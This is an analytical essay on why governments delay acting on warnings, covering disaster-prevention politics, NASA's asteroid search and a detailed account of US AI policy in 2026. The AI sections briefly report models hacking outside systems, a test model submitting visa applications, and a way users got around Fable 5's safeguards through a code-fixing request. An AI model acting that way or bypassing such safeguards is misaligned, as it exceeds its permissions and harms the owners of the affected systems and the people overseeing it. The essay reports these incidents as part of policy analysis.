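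Political hostility toward CISA explains the cuts better than doubt about hackers does. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026) that the president associates the agency with its former director Chris Krebs, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election that Trump lost. That is one anonymous account, but Cybersecurity Dive also attributes the cuts to the administration's hostility over CISA's election work.

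Officials' statements show that they knew about the staff shortage. In a November 2025 memo, CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, told staff that the cuts had limited the agency's work and that about 40% of posts in key areas were vacant. In January he told Congress that CISA had "the required staff". The private memo is better evidence of what he believed, because he had a political reason to reassure Congress. His successor, Nick Andersen, regards AI as a gamechanger for attackers and said in September, "We know the worst that can happen" (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*).

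The administration is now trying to hire while proposing further cuts. Its 2027 budget would eliminate nearly 900 more posts, according to a letter from the office of Rep. James Walkinshaw (2026) in which five House Democrats asked GAO to investigate. Some experts told Axios they had doubted CISA's effectiveness even before the cuts. But The Record's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* reports that state officials and companies say the agency now responds to them less.

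### The four questions

1. Who received the warning, and when? The Pentagon had it in 1970, Reagan in 1983 and Clinton by 1997. The public and most software buyers learned much less until the Morris worm, because the early reports and directives were classified.

2. What did they believe? Presidents and senior defence officials accepted that the networks were vulnerable. Many commanders and agency managers treated security as somebody else's problem, and few people could say how likely a disaster was.

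3. What could they have done? They could not have made the internet secure, since nobody knew how. They could have installed available fixes on government computers, put one adequately funded civilian agency in charge, and asked Congress to make software companies pay for some of the harm their faults caused.

4. What changed just before they acted? A film, a worm, an exercise and a break-in each led to a new directive or office. These steps improved coordination but left the costs and rewards for private companies much as they were. Microsoft moved when its customers threatened to leave, and the agencies repaired their date codes when the deadline was close enough for their own managers to take the blame.

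## Why do governments that believe a warning and could act on it still wait?

American officials accepted for decades that their computer networks were insecure, yet their agencies did not install available fixes. Neither disbelief nor a lack of means explains that well. An elected government that believes a warning still has a reason to wait, because prevention costs money now and voters may give it no credit for averting a disaster.

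### Do voters reward prevention?

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for that credit in US presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. For each of about 3,100 counties, they recorded the vote for the president's party, disaster damage, and federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. They separated spending on relief, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. Their regression compared each county with itself in other election years and removed national swings, so a county that always votes Republican or always floods does not distort the result.

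Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, but only for money paid directly to individuals. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Nationwide, each extra vote took roughly $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

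Healy and Malhotra estimate that preparedness was a much better investment. A 1% increase in spending, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next election cycle by about $49 million, so each dollar saved $7.37. Assuming that the projects lose 6% of their value a year and discounting future savings at 4%, they put the total return at about $15 per dollar. The saving in the first cycle could plausibly be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar, but even the low figure exceeds the cost. The estimate is also an average for past projects, and new ones may return less if the government built the best ones first.

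European studies have similar findings. Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied French mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Prevention plans reduced the damage disasters did to town budgets, but voters did not reward the mayors for them. In Germany, Bechtel and Hainmueller estimate that the response to the 2002 Elbe flood raised the governing party's vote share by 7 percentage points in the affected areas. A quarter of that gain remained in the 2005 election and none in 2009. If voters stop rewarding a party for its flood response within seven years, they are unlikely to remember which party paid for a flood wall.

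### Why sensible voters might punish prevention

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) use a formal model to show that fully rational voters could behave the same way. Voters in the model know that politicians spend too little on prevention, but still re-elect them at very high rates and would punish any politician who spent more.

The result in Hartmann's *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (2023) depends on how likely a disaster is and whether the politician is corrupt, neither of which voters can see. A corrupt politician can profit from prevention spending, so he will build defences that nobody needs.

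A government that believes a warning may still wait because acting on it would make voters suspect corruption. Suppose a fifth of mayors are corrupt and always want to build a flood wall. Honest mayors want one only where the river is dangerous, which is true in one town in ten. Out of 100 mayors, 20 corrupt ones and 8 honest ones would build. A voter who sees her mayor start a wall should therefore raise her estimate of the chance that he is corrupt from 20% to 71%, and vote for somebody else. The eight honest mayors can foresee this, so those who want to keep their jobs leave their towns unprotected. Telling voters that flood walls are generally good value would not help much, because they still wouldn't know whether their own town needed one.

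UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* (2022) describes a laboratory game that fits this theory. The political scientist Talbot Andrews and colleagues gave students real money and asked them to contribute towards preventing simulated disasters. The students playing leaders knew the true cost of prevention and could exaggerate it. When leaders could profit from exaggerating, the students playing citizens trusted them less and contributed less. But the game made cheating an obvious possibility, so it shows that people can reason like Gailmard and Patty's voters, but not that they do so at elections.

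Hartmann's own experiment suggests another reason for voters' doubts. In 2018, 810 villagers in flood-prone southern Malawi chose between pairs of imaginary parliamentary candidates. They gave less credit for work on a preparedness plan than for work on relief. When they were told that a plan had limited flood damage, however, they valued that about as highly as a donation to the village. A candidate's record of corruption made no significant difference to the credit for preparedness. The villagers seem to have doubted that preparedness works, which means a low e in the model p × L × e > C. But because they knew which candidates were corrupt, the experiment can't rule out that suspicion of corruption matters where voters have to guess.

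### Do voters want prevention after all?

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that Healy and Malhotra measured election results, not what voters want. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people who distrusted the government also put prevention first.

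The respondents also judged an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending on prevention won the governor more than three times as much extra support as spending on relief. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put eleven referendums on disaster prevention to actual voters, who approved nine, slightly above the usual approval rate. That is a small sample, and supporters held some of the referendums soon after a disaster.

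Both studies could be right. The survey told people what the governor had done, whereas real voters seldom hear that somebody has strengthened a dam. They hear a lot about relief because it follows an event already in the news. Politicians may also misjudge the public. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* found that Americans were as interested in preparedness as in relief. But according to research that Gilens and colleagues cite, state legislators wrongly think their constituents care more about relief. Politicians who make this mistake have little reason to advertise a new flood wall, so voters don't learn about it and they gain no votes from it.

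If this explanation is right, voters should reward prevention they can see. Healy and Malhotra found one suggestive case, a FEMA programme called Project Impact. In the late 1990s it gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and brought local businesses and community leaders into the planning. The change in the Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable in the participating counties than elsewhere. Those counties may have differed in other ways, so the programme may not have caused the difference. The Bush administration cancelled it in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was later credited with limiting the damage.

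A government may also hold back because its opponents could enjoy the benefits. Andersson and Lindvall (2018), in *Crises, Investments, and Political Institutions*, model a party in power that can accept a cost now for a larger gain after the next election, which it has an even chance of losing. It follows from their assumptions that the party will invest only if

cost < gain × (1 − α²/2)

α measures how far apart the two parties' policies are, from 0 for identical to 1 for opposite. Suppose a project costs 60 and will later yield 100. A government whose rival wants the opposite policies (α = 1) values the gain at only 50, because it expects no benefit if it loses, so it doesn't invest. If the parties are half as far apart (α = 0.5), it values the gain at 87.5 and invests. In this model, coalitions tend to invest more, because each party expects a share of power later, but they respond less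 well to sudden crises. Their higher investment agrees with Jacobs's finding that less concentrated power can help long-term policy.

### Looking for asteroids without the money

In 2005 Congress gave NASA until 2020 to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. These are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's, and one that size could devastate a region. By 2025 astronomers had found somewhat less than half of the estimated 25,000.

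NASA missed the deadline even though it accepted the danger, had a clear legal mandate, and had engineers who knew that an infrared telescope in space could do much of the searching. In March 2007, it told Congress that budget constraints prevented it from starting a new programme. The National Research Council reported in *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) that the administration had not requested new funds to meet the target and Congress had not appropriated any. The whole search had a budget of about $4 million in 2009.

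NASA's asteroid office therefore lacked capacity, but the government above it had enough. A telescope costing $1.2 billion over ten years would take less than 1% of NASA's budget. Congress stated its belief about asteroids in the law, but the budget showed that they were a low priority. NASA had already met an easier target. In 1998 it committed to finding 90% of the asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years, and it reached that share only a little late, mostly with telescopes on the ground.

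A lack of public interest doesn't explain the delay well either. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans said monitoring dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, and only 12% said the same of sending astronauts to the Moon. But presumably few of them choose a president based on asteroid monitoring.

Officials also run almost no risk of blame for waiting. An object 140 metres across hits the Earth roughly once in 20,000 years, so the chance of an impact during a four-year presidential term is about 1 in 5,000. Over a century it is 1 in 200, which is high enough to justify a telescope, but no one in particular is responsible for a risk over that period. In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured more than a thousand people, mostly through broken glass. The explosion made only a modest difference to the search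 budget, which reached $40 million in 2014 but had already risen to about $20 million in 2012.

NASA committed to building the telescope, NEO Surveyor, in late 2022. Earlier that year it had proposed cutting the project's annual budget from $143 million to about $40 million and delaying the launch by about two years, to help pay for other missions. Congress restored part of the money. The spacecraft was still in development in October 2026, when NASA (2026) reported progress on its sunshade. Under a contract signed in 2025, it will launch no earlier than September 2027. It will probably need at least ten years of observations to bring the total to 90%, so NASA is likely to reach the 2020 target in the late 2030s.

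### Doubting a danger because of the remedy

Incentives can also affect belief, because people may doubt a danger when they dislike the remedy. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay call this solution aversion. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), they gave Americans a scientific statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the century, together with a proposed policy. Some participants read about government regulation, such as a tax on emissions, and others about a free-market policy, such as profitable green technology. Only 22% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much when the remedy was regulation, compared with 55% when it was the free market. The proposed remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

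Democrats can do this too. In another of the experiments, people who favoured gun control played down how often violent burglaries happened when the proposed remedy was to loosen gun laws.

In the model p × L × e > C, the probability of a danger (p) does not depend on the cost of preventing it (C). These experiments suggest that a high C can lead people to lower their estimate of p. A government short of capacity faces a higher C, so it may also be quicker to doubt the warning. Conversely, a new, cheaper remedy could persuade officials that a danger is real. Britain's reversal on CFCs, once ICI saw a market for substitutes, may be an example.

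Republicans in the experiments who saw a forecast next to a carbon tax may also have distrusted the forecast because they guessed it came from political opponents. The participants were ordinary members of the public, with nothing to lose by being wrong. A minister has expert advisers, which should reduce the effect, but also has to answer for the remedy, which may increase it.

### Choosing not to know

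People can also avoid an unwelcome duty by not finding out about it. Ralph Hertwig and Christoph Engel, in *Homo Ignorans* (2016), define deliberate ignorance as a person's or group's conscious choice not to seek or use information.

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, 2007) describes an experiment in which people chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each. About 74% chose the equal split. In a second version, participants saw only their own payment but could click a button to see the stranger's at no cost. About 44% did not click. When the hidden payments matched those in the first version, only 38% chose the equal split. Many people were willing to be fair if they knew how their choice affected the stranger, but preferred not to know.

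Staff can keep an organisation ignorant of a risk by choosing what to measure and whom to tell. In *The logic of strategic ignorance* (2012), the sociologist Linsey McGoey examined the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of Ketek, an antibiotic later linked to liver failure. She argues that ignorance can be an asset because it helps institutions deny liability after a crisis. She found that companies, doctors and officials involved in drug regulation often compete to claim that they knew the least. An EU official describes the same tactic in a superior who wanted to be able to say that he had never received a report.

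The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* shows how believing that a problem can't be fixed can discourage people from investigating it. In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the shuttle's wing during launch. Engineers asked for military satellites or telescopes to photograph the damage, but Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, stopped the request. She had told colleagues that foam damage was not really an issue during the flight because there was not much they could do about it. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Investigators later concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if managers had learned of the damage early enough.

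Ordinary disbelief also played a part, because an analysis had suggested that the damage was not dangerous and Ham could not find out who needed the pictures. But if managers think they have no remedy, searching for damage can only bring bad news. If they don't search, they never learn how serious the problem is and have no reason to prepare a remedy for next time.

### Why change follows disasters

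Johnson and Madin's *Paradigm Shifts in Security Strategy* gives five reasons why governments often adapt only after a disaster. Hypothetical dangers do not stimulate people's senses as real ones do, and psychological biases favour the status quo. Dominant leaders entrench their own preferred policies, organisations resist change, and elections offer little reward for expensive preparation against unlikely and often invisible threats. A disaster can weaken all these obstacles at once, which would explain why governments act after one when years of reports had not persuaded them to.

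To test the idea, Johnson and Madin took a list of seven turning points in American security policy since the Second World War, originally from the US Air War College. They judged that each one followed a disaster for which the United States was unprepared, with three partial exceptions. One of these was the collapse of the Soviet Union, which was a disaster only for the Soviet side.

Johnson and Madin's test is weak, and they call for a fuller one. They count the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan as a disaster for the United States, so "disaster" covers almost any bad news from abroad. A list of dramatic turning points also leaves out small adjustments that prevented trouble. Because the list includes only cases of change, it cannot show how often disasters lead to no change.

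In Healy and Malhotra's data, counties that suffered more damage did not receive significantly more preparedness money, so ordinary disasters seem to have had little effect on prevention. Hurricane Katrina, an extraordinary disaster, had an effect 2,000 miles away in California. Experts had described the state's Central Valley levees as a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, seven months before the hurricane. In November 2006 Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, with 64% in favour. Supporters cited Katrina on the ballot. California gained no new engineers or legal powers from the hurricane, so public attention explains the timing better than capacity does.

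### How preparedness decays

Public attention to a risk soon fades. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding the city. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed, which exaggerates the fall, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

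When Katrina struck New Orleans, the city's defences had already suffered from a loss of interest. After Hurricane Betsy flooded the city in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the levees and planned to finish in 1978. It postponed completion to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina arrived in 2005. Hurricane Andrew prompted President Clinton to reorganise FEMA after 1992, but preparedness lapsed again during the years without a major storm. Federal spending on preparedness for natural disasters, excluding firefighting grants, fell from $1.59 per person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election, which Healy and Malhotra attribute to the new priority on terrorism.

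Defences also decay without any decision to cut them. If nobody maintains them, they lose half their value in about 11 years at the 6% annual rate that Healy and Malhotra assume. Staff retire, equipment ages, and no emergency exposes the loss. Each quiet year also makes the danger seem less likely, so belief and capacity decline together, until a later government may be unable to respond.

Measures that don't depend on annual funding decisions may last longer. For example, the redesigned control rods in Russia's Chernobyl-type reactors have outlasted the data office that the American nuclear regulator set up after Three Mile Island.

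### Is "political will" an explanation?

People often blame delays like these on a lack of political will, but that explains a delay only if there is evidence for it other than the delay itself. *Defining Political Will* (2010), by Lori Ann Post, Amber Raile and Eric Raile, defines political will as the extent of committed support among key decision makers for a particular solution to a particular problem, which a researcher can measure before the decision. Finding that support was weak still doesn't show why it was weak or what would strengthen it.

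Asking about votes, money and blame separately is more useful. Four cases that moved at very different speeds show how the three can diverge.

| Case | Votes | Money | Blame for waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US asteroid search, 2005–20 | Popular in surveys, but probably decided few votes | Congress set a target without new funds | Almost none in any one term | Missed the target |
| British policy on CFCs, mid-1980s | Public fairly indifferent | Exports earned foreign currency | Low, since most harm lay decades ahead | Resisted controls |
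| US swine flu programme, 1976 | Ford faced a contest for his party's nomination | $135 million within weeks | High if people had died | Very fast |
| US year 2000 repairs | Probably decided few votes | More than $3 billion in emergency funds | High, with a fixed date and public grades | On time after a late start |

In these four cases, the governments that acted quickly were the ones whose officials expected blame for waiting. Strong public support did not produce an asteroid telescope, and the year 2000 repairs succeeded with little sign that they would win votes. Four cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that the remedy depends on why a government is waiting. A government that fears losing votes may need to make its prevention work easier for voters to see, while one that objects to the price may need someone else to pay, as the Multilateral Fund did for China and India.

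Blame is harder to arrange, as Stephen Horn found when he graded agencies on computer security.

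## What did the United States do when officials' view of AI risk changed in 2026?

In most of the earlier cases, a government's beliefs changed at about the same time as its budget or its politics, so it is hard to tell which one led it to act. The effect of belief is easier to isolate in the United States in 2026. Within weeks of a new AI model appearing in April, an administration that had mocked warnings about AI was repeating some of them. The federal office that tests advanced models still had little money and no power over the companies that make them. If disbelief had been the main obstacle, we would expect the government to have acted soon afterwards with the means it already had. It did act within two months, though mostly by asking companies to cooperate.

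### The starting point

Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, an emergency industrial powers law, to make companies training the largest models share certain safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, and three days later issued a replacement aimed at removing barriers to American leadership in AI. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the tools he discarded included a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of companies' red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

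Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts how senior officials had publicly dismissed AI risk. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". David Sacks, then the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, complained of a "doomer industrial complex" (doomers are people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe). In June 2025, when the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

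The administration also acted on this position, pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee as late as spring 2026 to weaken or abandon bills on AI safety and transparency. The belief implied by its actions therefore matched what it said in public.

### What Mythos could do

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and declined to release it to the public. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that in testing the model had found faults in every major operating system and web browser, some believed to be decades old. Anthropic's last public model had found about 500 previously unknown faults in open-source software. Mythos could find tens of thousands, and unlike earlier models it could also write the code to exploit them.

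Mythos was a warning that officials could check for themselves instead of relying on Anthropic's claims. The NSA used the model to look for security flaws in Microsoft's products. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called financial executives to an urgent meeting. OpenAI soon previewed a model with similar abilities, so one company's restraint could no longer contain the danger. The White House objected on security grounds when Anthropic proposed expanding access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120.

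### The order Trump didn't sign

On 5 May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying a process for releasing future models only after they had proved safe, "just like an FDA drug". In *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, Goldman (2026) described the administration as close to adopting many of the policies it had criticised.

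Hassett's comparison to the Food and Drug Administration implied compulsory licensing, because drug companies can't sell a new medicine until the agency approves it. The executive order that officials drafted was much weaker. Companies could volunteer their most capable models for government review up to 90 days before release, and under one clause, the order could not be interpreted as authorizing mandatory licensing.

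Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives. About three hours before the ceremony, with some of the guests already in the air, the White House called it off, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. Several explanations emerged:

- Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.
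- Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, telephoned Trump that morning. He reportedly passed on the fear that a voluntary review would harden into a licensing system.
- A source told Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted".
- A technology industry source questioned why the Treasury would lead the work on software faults, when other agencies had more expertise.

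Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also helped persuade the White House. Musk denied it, and Meta said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only after the cancellation. The industry was divided, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary system, according to Fortune (2026). Trump's own movement was divided too. Days earlier, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged him to make testing mandatory.

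### The voluntary review

Trump signed a version of the executive order on 2 June, twelve days late. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) called the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identified two notable differences. The government would get up to 30 days with a model instead of 90, and the Commerce Secretary was added to the list of officials to consult.

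The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. A developer that declines can still release its model.

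The order provided no new money. It directed the budget office to check whether existing grant programmes had funds that could go to AI tools for detecting software faults.

Even a voluntary review needs staff. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, doubted whether CAISI could handle all the models that might arrive, and cited a recent three-month period in which companies released six. At that rate, CAISI would be testing about six models at any one time if each review took 90 days, and about two if each took 30. But a 30-day review would give testers only a third as long to find each model's faults.

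The system was also hard for outsiders to judge. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework, which was still confidential.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released two more models in June: Mythos 5, for selected users, and Fable 5, a version for the public with more safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company by letter to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not readily separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. This was the first time the government had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

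No law gave the Commerce Department a general power to block an unsafe model, so it used export controls. The likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters about computer chips bound for China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* said that the power was not new but called the breadth of this order unprecedented.

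The evidence behind the directive is disputed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had got around Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said these flaws were minor and that other companies' models could find them too. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised concerns with the White House beforehand.

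Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said CAISI was responsible for assessing models. He acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the decision and said the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives CAISI a much smaller role. The agency seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But the decision came from a "war of influence" among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, several business leaders and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The two accounts are compatible if CAISI supplied an assessment and others decided what to do with it.

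More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hindering legitimate defensive work (Cyber Security News, 2026). On 26 June the department let a group of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on how it released future models, and report malicious use. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

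### Incidents, an accord and a set of deadlines

By September the danger extended beyond criminals or foreign spies misusing a model. OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems, and the *New York Times* reported that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. These events were part of what *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet.

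On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws or regulations only vaguely. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

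Trump then created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. One of its first concerns was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of such incidents, and began planning a reporting system. They also asked the president's science advisers to study AI risks. They did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

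The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. They also agreed to adopt minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by then. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

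These commitments are more specific than the accord, but they are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies will also hire the auditors themselves. In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) had objected that safety claims rested entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors they had chosen. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar weakness before Fukushima, because it got most of its information from the power companies.

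### What happened to CAISI

CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, a small fraction of its British counterpart's budget. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The centre had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research on OpenAI's language models. But neither the companies nor other agencies had to follow its advice. CAISI was also losing leaders and independence while the government was beginning to address AI risk.

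| 2026 | Federal response to AI risk | At CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| April | Urgent meeting with financial executives about Mythos | White House removes the new head, Collin Burns, after four days |
| May | Testing agreements; cancelled signing | Commerce Department deletes its web page on the agreements |
| June | Voluntary review; directive against Anthropic | Officials tell the centre to stop publishing its evaluations |
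| July | Kessler defends the directive in Congress | Burns's successor, Fall, resigns after three months |
| September–October | Accord; task force | No permanent head; new name, CAISSI |
| November | Task force's 120-day review continues | Reports emerge that the White House has asked officials to report to it informally |

Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of his appointment. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that federal AI testing again had no permanent leader after Fall left. The head of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was still CAISI's acting director in November.

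The report of informal White House supervision comes from two anonymous former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear the White House could change or suppress findings the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

### Did officials change their minds?

The June directive is the best evidence that some officials had come to see AI risk as real, because the administration had reasons not to issue it. The administration had spent more than a year promising to stay out of the industry's way. It then cut off a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and allied governments lost access too. Officials who still thought the danger was hype would have had little reason to do this, except to hurt the company. Officials' statements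 are weaker evidence. For example, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons on the day the government lifted the controls.

Officials did not all change their minds together. Bessent was reportedly in a group that took AI risk seriously and wanted Trump to sign the May order, while Sacks worked to stop it. Trump cancelled a mild order, signed almost the same one twelve days later, and in September was content with self-policing. His behaviour is consistent with having come to think AI could be dangerous but worrying more about losing to China.

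Outside observers disagree about how far policy moved. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious stance in the June order and a national security memorandum issued a few days later. CSIS concludes that Mythos did very little to change the administration's overall approach. They disagree partly because Klare compares the new policy with the freedom companies had in 2025, while CSIS compares it with the licensing that officials discussed in May. The change from 2025 was large, because a government that had ended its own testing requirements was now asking for early access to models.

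### Was the concern only about hacking?

Officials may really have changed their minds, but only about cyberattacks. The classified test in the June order covers only that risk. Bessent worried about banks, and the agencies in charge were the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. An official could be certain that Mythos would find holes in a bank's software and still think it far-fetched that AI might help someone make a biological weapon or that it might escape its makers' control.

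A limited change in officials' views explains better than a broad one why much of the June 2026 order concerned the government's own computers, and why hostility to people like Amodei continued that summer. Similarly, British officials before 2020 believed in the risk of pandemic influenza but expected outbreaks of other new diseases to stay small.

Officials' concern widened in the autumn. The study the task force commissioned covers biosecurity and "model control and accountability" as well as cybersecurity, and the December deadlines deal mainly with models that get into systems on their own. Officials seem to have accepted each danger after seeing an example of it. A warning alone was not enough, since Amodei had asked for mandatory testing for loss of control in June, three months before the accord.

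### How much influence did the industry have?

Lobbying probably delayed and weakened the May order. Some in the industry had pushed for a review of only 14 days, and Sacks dropped his opposition once the limit fell from 90 days to 30, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). But the draft already ruled out mandatory licensing before the phone calls of 20 and 21 May, so the calls can't explain why the system was voluntary.

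The industry was also divided. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the order that Sacks opposed, and in June a technology executive's reported complaint led to more government control. In these episodes, a few people could reach the president or his staff directly. This access made policy unpredictable, but it did not always push policy towards inaction.

Voters gave the administration a reason to do more. CSIS reports that Americans overwhelmingly wanted federal AI regulation even if it slowed innovation, and congressional elections were due in November. In the model p × L × e > C, the administration may have raised its estimate of p after Mythos but still thought C was too high because it feared regulation would let China catch up. That fear may have been sincere, but it also suited companies that did not want to wait 90 days to sell a product.

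The accord fits these incentives well. It let Trump show that he was acting, and it required almost nothing of the government. It also lets officials shift blame to the companies. Sacks praised them for "accepting responsibility", and if a model causes a disaster, officials can point to the promises its maker signed.

### Was Anthropic the target?

The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Burns was then removed. The June directive covered only Anthropic's models, although the company said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws.

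There is also evidence against a vendetta. In late June OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. Other officials were trying to get Mythos for more federal agencies. The controls lasted less than three weeks. The administration's allies deny that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the directive.

*Politico* reported that Amodei had resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). That could explain, without a grudge, why Anthropic received an order while OpenAI went along with a request. It would also mean that the government backed its supposedly voluntary system with a threat. Kessler came close to confirming this in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary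 process.

If the government published CAISI's evaluation of Fable alongside one of GPT-5.5, outsiders could see whether it had held the two models' developers to the same standard. But the government had stopped CAISI's publications days before the directive, so its best evidence against the charge of favouritism stayed secret.

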